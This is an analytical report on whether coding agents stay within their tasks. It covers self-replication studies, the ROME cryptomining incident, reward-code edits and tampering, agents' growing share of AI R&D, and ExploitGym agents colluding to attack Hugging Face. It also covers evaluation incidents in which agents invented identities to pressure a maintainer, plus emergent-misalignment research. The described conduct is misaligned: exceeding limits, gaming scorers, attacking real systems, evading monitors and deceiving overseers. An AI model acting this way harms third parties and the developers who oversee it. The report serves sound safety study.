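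Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on cheap hardware, got another model running on eight of nine kinds of machine. Centrum.cz reports that the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. Reading error messages and keeping notes on what worked made replication more likely here. Both are a normal part of programming, which makes this result more relevant to coding agents.

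Such a population would be large but weak. The study estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, a real botnet of about two million hijacked devices, could run some 133,000 copies with the combined power of at most 40 high-end accelerators. Each copy would have about 0.0003 of an accelerator. The copies would run slowly, but they would be hard to remove because there would be no central machine to switch off. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers as calling such a population a "digital slime mold".

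### The ROME incident

In all these experiments, researchers told the agents to spread. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, gives one of the few detailed accounts of an agent diverting resources without being told to. The paper introduces ROME, an open-weight agent model that the team trained on software and command-line tasks. The last phase of training was reinforcement learning on such tasks in sandboxes.

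Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed it starting the actions that led to the traffic. In one case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address that would let someone there bypass the firewall and access the server. It also mined cryptocurrency on accelerators meant for training. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed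 for the tasks.

*Let It Flow* explains these actions as "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. The word "instrumental" suggests that they helped the agent achieve something, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that its tasks didn't require them, since mining coins doesn't make a failing test pass. The model might instead have reproduced commands from its training material, which included terminal sessions from developer forums, or followed hostile instructions in something it had downloaded. The account of the incident doesn't rule out either explanation. It includes no transcript and omits how often the mining happened, who would have received the coins and what was at the outside address.

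The facts are better supported than the explanation because the firewall and the model's logs are separate records that agree, though both come from the team that trained the model. Nothing in the account suggests that ROME copied its weights anywhere. It did acquire resources, but only in a limited sense, by misusing computing power already within its reach. It didn't need great skill for this, since it solved only about a quarter of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of safe behaviour.

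Researchers have also designed situations to provoke agents into copying themselves without instructions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. In another experiment they cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service going and had access to a cluster of servers. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by late 2025.

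### Where the machines already are

Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes lasting access to servers, and the money to pay for them, as still a major obstacle for agents. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* recounts that agents under test got into outside companies' servers in the summer of 2026. Engineers contained the consequences by switching the models off, but that might not be enough if copies were running elsewhere.

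Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in places that companies have already set up to run powerful models. AI companies already have the accelerators and software for running models, and the agent in the ROME case was already using them. An agent inside such a company wouldn't need to rent a server, pass an identity check or move a terabyte across the internet.

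## Can a coding agent change the systems that train and run AI?

Much of the process that produces an AI model is software, and coding agents now write a large part of that software. An agent inside an AI company can therefore affect later models without copying itself anywhere.

### Which parts of AI development are software

A company that trains a language model collects text and runs programs that remove duplicates, spam and anything else it doesn't want the model to learn. Training code feeds the text through the model and adjusts the weights. For reinforcement learning, the company also needs practice tasks, sandboxes to run them in and a program that assigns the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Other programs test the finished model, load it onto accelerators and distribute users' requests among them.

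A model's weights result from its training data and code, so changing either one changes the next model, even though programmers don't normally edit the weights by hand. A change to the harness takes effect sooner, on the model already in use.

Training and running AI depends partly on things that aren't software, such as chips, electricity, money and decisions about what to build. But even an agent with permission to edit only one file of training code can affect what a model learns if the company uses that file to train it.

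### How one line of reward code changes the next model

Suppose a company is training a new model to repair programs. For each attempt, the reward program runs ten tests that the model can't see, and the reward is the share that pass. Sometimes a repaired program gets stuck, so a test never finishes and the whole training run has to wait. An engineer asks a coding agent to stop these delays. The agent adds a time limit and excludes any test that exceeds it from the calculation. The reward is now the number of tests passed divided by the number that finished, instead of by ten.

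| Attempt | Passed | Failed | Timed out | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct repair | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Program that often gets stuck | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Under the old rule, the mostly correct repair earned twice as much reward as the program that gets stuck, but under the new rule it earns less. This change can affect the model in training without the model having any information about it, because reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour earned more reward more likely, even if it first happened by accident.

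A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model makes only these two kinds of attempt, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a stuck program by e^d, where d is its reward minus the reward for the mostly correct repair. Stuck programs start as 1% of attempts. Under the old rule, d is −0.4, and after 25 rounds they make up fewer than one attempt in two million. Under the new rule, d is 0.2, and they make up 60% of attempts after 25 rounds and more than 99% after 50. Real training is much less regular, but it shifts the share of stuck programs in the same direction.

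Meanwhile, the average reward on the company's charts goes up, which looks like progress. A separate test that still divides by ten would reveal the problem, but if the engineers build the test with the new function, it will show the same false improvement.

The agent's edit was an unintended side effect of assigned work. The engineer wanted shorter waits and did not want to reward stuck programs. If the engineer had asked for exactly this formula, the edit would have been an assigned change, although a bad one. It would have been an unauthorised change if the agent's job had been to speed up data loading and the agent had altered the reward program anyway.

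All three can produce identical code, so a company can't tell from the code alone which one happened. They also need different precautions. Withholding write access to the reward program prevents many unauthorised changes, but an agent that maintains that program needs the access. For side effects, the company has to rely on careful review and on tests that don't contain the same fault.

### The work that companies assign to agents

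OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that release, track patterns during training and propose fixes. Its engineers used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model and find bugs in how the harness assembled the model's input. During the launch, the model helped adjust the size of the computing clusters as traffic rose and fell.

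GPT-5.3-Codex also helped to evaluate itself. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did in each turn, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple classifiers, ran them over the session logs and reported that users were happier. The result may well be right, but the model designed the measurement of its own performance.

Some headlines said that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called this an overstatement, because OpenAI had described jobs that coding agents were already doing at other software companies, such as managing deployments and handling test results. The correction is fair, but it also means that a coding agent needs no special training in AI research to work on an AI company's systems, since much of the work is ordinary software maintenance.

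Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts merged lines of production code that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records have gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

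In September 2026, Anthropic added a measure of who directs the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a person in the loop. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and concluded that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which means that Claude at least did large parts of it under close direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

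Claude can write 80% of the code while leading only 26% of the work because an engineer can direct every step and still have Claude write the code. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become, and estimates of that vary widely. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup from August 2026, which is much lower than one might expect from its other figures.

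| What Anthropic estimated | Compared with | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 2024 | 8 times as much | Count of lines |
| Output per person, March 2026 | Working without AI | About 4 times as much | Median guess of 130 research staff |
| Speed of AI research, August 2026 | Working without AI | Less than twice as fast | Company's judgement |

Anthropic says that the first figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more lines of code aren't necessarily better ones, and that the second is probably somewhat too high as well. But the three could differ even if all of them were accurate. If writing code takes half of a project's time and an agent does that half eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole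 can go. Anthropic has seen this happen with code review, which people can't do as quickly as Claude writes code.

OpenAI also found that agents depend on people for longer jobs. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

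These are the companies' own figures, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own staff's.

### Can a model rewrite its own reward?

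A model that learns to write programs that get stuck is reward hacking, because it exploits the existing reward calculation. In reward tampering, the model changes the calculation itself, which it can do only if it can access the reward code from the environment it works in.

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that offered increasing opportunities to cheat. The models then had a chance to rewrite their own reward function, and some of them did, although their training had never explicitly taught them to. The rate was below 1%, according to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Retraining the models not to cheat did not eliminate the tampering, nor did training them to be harmless.

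A rate below 1% may be tolerable in ordinary use, where a person might notice the occasional failure. It is more worrying in training, because successful tampering earns a high reward and so becomes more common, and the stuck programs also started at 1%.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers had trained the models to cheat, step by step. A company would normally try to remove opportunities to cheat from its training, though it might miss some. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for reward hacking in general as "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality rather than an estimate of probability. They point out that Denison and colleagues showed what models can do after such training, but not how readily models would do it under natural conditions.

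The other reward-hacking study in their review, by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also exploited loopholes in their tasks. Uuk and colleagues are concerned that the study's prompts may have influenced the models. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show how current models behave. Later experiments have linked reward hacking in training to misconduct well beyond the original tasks.

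On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents "had compromised our research infrastructure", OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran the isolated environments for training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents changed any reward or training code, so this isn't a known case of reward tampering. ROME, the Alibaba-affiliated model that mined cryptocurrency on training hardware, isn't one either. But in both cases agents acted without authorisation on the systems where models are trained, and an agent would have to do that before it could tamper with a real reward program.

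### Could specialised tools do the research instead?

Drexler argues in a 2019 report that nobody has to give a general agent this kind of access. In his view, automating research separates recursive improvement, in which AI helps to produce better AI, from AI agency. Developers can use many specialised tools, each for a different part of the work, and the technology improves without any single agent rewriting itself. He also distinguishes doing research from guiding and monitoring it. People could leave the fast research cycle to machines and still direct it.

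Under this plan, one tool might suggest filters for the training data, another might speed up the training code, and a third might compare test scores. None would need a password for the company's clusters, and the tool that speeds up code wouldn't need to be told what the code is for.

Some work at AI companies does look like this. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't show that real training became 52 times faster. But the goal and the measure are fixed in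 advance, and a system could do the job in a sandbox with no network connection.

People also still choose the direction of research, as Drexler expected. OpenAI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, its researchers increased their use of agents in every category of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

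Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents nearly all the phases of a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

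Agents are getting better at judging what to try next, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked several models what they would have done instead. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen a good next step, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

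The companies have departed from Drexler's plan by using the same general agents for many parts of the work, often with wide access. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A tool with access to only one component would have had trouble finding the cause, because nobody knew in advance which component was at fault.

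The agents also get less guidance from outside the loop than the word "oversight" suggests. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to people.

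A Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public website. If the reviewer and the agent that wrote the code run on similar models, they may overlook the same mistakes.

Drexler's design therefore seems feasible for jobs that people can specify and score in advance. It is poorly suited to tracking down unexpected faults in a large system, which is one of the jobs where the companies find general agents most useful.

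### Do the improvements feed on themselves?

If agents help to build better agents, which then help even more, progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and works out when it would happen. The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In its model, algorithmic efficiency rises when developers can reach the same ability with less computing power for training.

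The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they estimate at about 1;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured well;
- the number of index points gained per unit of proportional growth in efficiency, which they estimate at about 6.5.

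With these values, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. To keep the process going, those 0.065 points have to increase research effort by another 1%, or about 15% per point. If they increase it by less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and progress slows unless the company adds people or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model didn't clearly show any gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points, well below 15%. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per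 point.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs, though. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold annual growth when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still only triples each year, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and they think the gain per point has been rising. Their evidence suggests that the process probably doesn't sustain itself yet, but this is much less certain than a comparison of 9% and 15% implies.

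Even if coding agents did accelerate AI development, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and agents can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing needs almost to zero would halve the total, and further work on it would help little. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as when making a program run faster. Larger changes to a model's design are harder to check. Running more experiments also requires more AI chips, however many ideas the agents generate.

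Specialisation gives little protection here, because the process needs only the abilities that improve AI research. An agent that was very good at optimising training code but poor at law or management would still speed up the next round. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Agents can also speed up AI research and development enough to matter well before they take over the whole process. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, for overlooking this possibility.

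## Does a narrow assignment keep an agent's conduct within its task?

An agent that maintains an AI company's training code could do a lot of damage there, but it would do none if it kept to its assigned work. The third premise of the case against boundedness is that a narrow assignment doesn't ensure that it will. There are two arguments for this premise. One is that going outside the task can be the easiest way to complete it, so even an agent with no aim beyond the task may do so. The other is that training can give a model bad dispositions that affect all its work, including work unrelated to the training.

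### How a narrow goal leads out of the task

In 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the player breaks into a practice network to find hidden data, the flag. Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model tried to reach the flag by publishing malicious software on a public registry. It needed an account to do this, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to buy one. All of them failed, but it then found an email provider that didn't require a number. The software was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

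The model's goal was to get one piece of data in one exercise, and it still had a reason to seek money. Drexler had argued that resources help only with goals that extend far into the future, but this goal ended with the exercise.

A simplified calculation shows when training favours going outside the task. Let p be the agent's chance of success if it stays within the assignment, and q its chance if it doesn't. Success earns a reward of 1. Overstepping costs a penalty k, but only if the developer catches it, which happens with probability d. On average, overstepping then earns more whenever

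q − dk > p.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, so the agent doesn't have to work this out. On an easy task, p is close to 1 and overstepping can gain very little. On an impossible task, p is 0, so without a penalty any chance of success is enough to favour overstepping. If q is 0.2 on such a task and the developer catches one overstep in ten, the penalty has to be more than twice the reward to deter overstepping.

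The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after genies who grant wishes literally. He applies the term to a British case described below (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026). If this argument is right, agents should overstep mainly when they are stuck, and mainly in ways that help with the task. If training had instead given them a generally bad character, they should also behave badly when they gain nothing from it.

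### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. The two detailed accounts of what happened are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

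About 1,200 agents found they could leave each other messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents used a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

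Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks. Instead they worked for days on ways to fool the check they expected, and that work led to the attack.

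METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR acknowledges that these two motives are hard to tell apart and that an AI model did the sorting with little human checking. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions, but on either account they were after a passing score.

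The agents also overstepped mainly when they were stuck. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had let them work longer.

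The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One went ahead because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. At least one agent refused to take part, and when another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a third vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Agents that reliably stopped and reported back would have counted against the premise, but METR found only three to six that considered telling a human, and none that did.

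But a narrow goal doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which an agent aiming only at its own score would have no reason to do. OpenAI thinks this came from training models to cooperate through an official tool. In rare cases, agents improvised their own channels for cooperating during training and were rewarded for it. So some of the conduct seems to have been a habit carried over from training, rather than a step towards the assigned goal or a sign of malice.

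ExploitGym is also a hacking test, and an agent told to break into one program may be more willing to break into another. But the trouble had started in May, during training on much more ordinary work. Two agents tried to get missing files through the package service, though nobody had asked either of them to attack anything. The first needed linked files to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access, so it tried to break out through the service. Four days later, the second used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a file of protein data.

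### Incidents in other hacking tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. A week after the disclosure, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which built RepliBench, also found an incident.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Tens of thousands of agents | 122 runs | 141,006 runs reviewed |
| Extent of the known overstepping | About 700 agents in the attack | 10 runs | 6 runs |
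| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Allowed | Open by mistake |
| Outside target | Hugging Face | An open-source project and its maintainers | Three organisations |

These figures don't give comparable rates. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in most of them it may never have had a reason to.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

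AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In other runs, the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI still doesn't know how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

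The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's three incidents, since Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. The models reacted differently to signs that this was false. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its software would be an attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. A newer internal model realised that its target was real and stopped, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one.

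Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It sees some grounds for hope in the newest model's behaviour, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that an agent can attack a stranger's systems while staying within its task as it understands it, so keeping to an assignment limits an agent's effects only if the agent knows where the assignment ends.

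### Training on insecure code

The second argument for the premise comes from training experiments. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness and didn't mention it. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

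Experiments of this kind need controls, because something else about the training might have caused the change. In one control, the training answers contain secure code. In another, usually called the educational control, the code has the same weaknesses, but the user requests them for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. If only the model trained on undisclosed weaknesses turns malicious, neither programming practice nor insecure code by itself can be the cause.

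In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that training on correct code did not produce it. They also showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and five other subjects produced it more strongly than training on insecure code did. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

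To explain this, Wang and colleagues separated the model's internal activity into about two million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. One of them, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. A model's original training text presumably contains many malicious characters. Training on harmful answers may then make the model more likely to play such a character in general, because that is a simple way to produce those answers. This would also explain why it took only about 200 harmless examples to remove the effect from the model trained on insecure code.

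*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports part of this explanation. In every model it examined, the training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role play, and weakened features for refusing requests and for the model's identity as an assistant. But most of the features that changed seemed unrelated to alignment.

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one replication, by Schreiber and Goldstein, that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both among the largest. In another, by Dickson, well under 1% of answers were misaligned, though still about ten times the rate before training. Dickson's educational control also produced more misaligned answers than the original model, so permission didn't eliminate the effect.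 *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the phenomenon "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied, and suggests that the choice of training examples and test questions may account for some of it.

The controls are more relevant to coding agents than the malicious answers are, because developers try to train on good code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the average change across 104 control runs was close to zero (−0.023 on the benchmark's scale). The one clear exception was a model trained on secure code, at 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Training on code might itself have a small effect in some models, but one run in 104 is weak evidence. Specialising a model in software doesn't normally seem to harm its character, as long as the training rewards honest work.

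### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

A coding model can often pass a faulty test by cheating, so training doesn't always reward honest work. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments that allowed this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developer's aims.

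The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't develop the other misconduct. This probably works because the model associates cheating with untrustworthy characters, and cheating with permission doesn't suggest such a character.

Jose and Stastny, working with Redwood Research, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat. Then they put the trained models in invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to prevent the installation of a system that would monitor it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could get a larger role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Models that had learned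 to cheat behaved clearly worse than before, but models that never discovered cheating did not, and those that had cheated with permission mostly did not either.

Before the model learned to cheat, they also used about 56,000 artificial documents to try to persuade it that cheating was a useful way to find faults. The model accepted this view when questioned and defended it in debates. But its stated opinion was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it, because it then became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents (0.37 to 0.55 on their scale, against 0.25 to 0.36).

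A replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting as a remedy. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The second finding may matter more for a coding agent, because an agent that deceives its overseers makes its other faults harder to notice. Jose and Stastny's result is less alarming because their models ended up cheating nearly every time, which a company would probably notice and correct.

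According to OpenAI, the model behind the Hugging Face attack had learned to cheat more often during training, so emergent misalignment could have played a part. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose. But the agents' actions fit a narrow goal better. They altered records to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR found little reasoning about hiding from people. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

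### Failures of alignment or failures of security?

OpenAI says in its public summary that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In its technical report, it calls the same actions a by-product of the models' attempts to solve those tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could use a particular weakness, while the models were trying to get a passing score.

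Many people who work in computer security see mainly a failure to take ordinary precautions, and plenty of evidence supports them. OpenAI had given many separate jobs the same password for the package service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. About a week later, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It replaced the service and fixed the weakness they had used, then resumed testing on 7 July. It didn't notice the agents' new activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

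AISI did not monitor its agents as they worked. Anthropic and its testing partner had not checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment one. It has a commercial interest in that view because it sells the model, but the view is reasonable for the runs in which Claude took its targets to be simulated. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real company.

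On the alignment reading, poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried or why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger. OpenAI's agents also had instructions to use only the intended weakness and a warning that any other method would fail, but many treated the warning as another check to get around. Better barriers would have prevented these attacks, but they will have to keep improving if more capable agents keep looking for ways out.

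The best evidence of how much an agent's surroundings matter comes from a later OpenAI experiment. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness from its commercial products and their standing instructions, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by more than 99%. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack.

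So the conduct wasn't a fixed trait of the model, and a developer can change it a great deal without retraining. This supports reading the July incidents as a security failure, since OpenAI already had these measures and hadn't used them in the test. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 7 attackers out of 700, and it took only one agent to start the main message board. The measures also worked by changing what the agent tried to do, which is in effect alignment. It would therefore be hard to classify the incidents as only a security failure or only an alignment failure.

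### Does optimisation keep a system on task?

In the training that led to the Hugging Face attack, one agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and give it a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched the machine, gave itself full control and changed the time directly, and it received a reward for this. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over part of one of the training runs behind the model. This is close to the opposite of what Drexler argued, which is that training for quality and low cost on one task removes whatever doesn't serve that task.

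This doesn't contradict Drexler's claim, which he made conditional on penalties for side effects and resource use. In the earlier calculation's terms, k was zero in OpenAI's training whenever nobody noticed the overstep. Passenger seats don't help a race car win, but breaking into a neighbouring system does help an agent if only the result counts, so optimisation keeps and improves that ability. ROME, which mined cryptocurrency during training, is a less clear case because its mining didn't obviously serve any task.

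Drexler also thought that well-optimised systems would have no spare time for distant ambitions. OpenAI's agents had plenty of time, because the company wanted to measure the most they could do and let some of them work far longer than its products allow. They used the time to research a scorer and attack another company, though not to plan for world domination. Agents with less time joined in less often, which suggests that tight limits on effort help keep an agent on task, as Drexler expected. But customers who want an agent to work on its own for days will not want such tight limits.

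Adding the missing penalties is difficult. Users sometimes want an unexpected shortcut, and OpenAI says this makes the boundary hard to draw in training. Penalties also apply only to detected oversteps, so an agent can learn to overstep in ways that are harder to detect.

Emergent misalignment raises a different problem for Drexler, who pictured narrow training as producing a narrow system. Betley and colleagues trained a model only on programming, yet its answers on other subjects changed, because they had started from a general model that had already learned much besides programming. A system that had only ever learned to translate would have no malicious characters to imitate. The control experiments fit his view better, since narrow training on correct work usually left the model's other behaviour unchanged.

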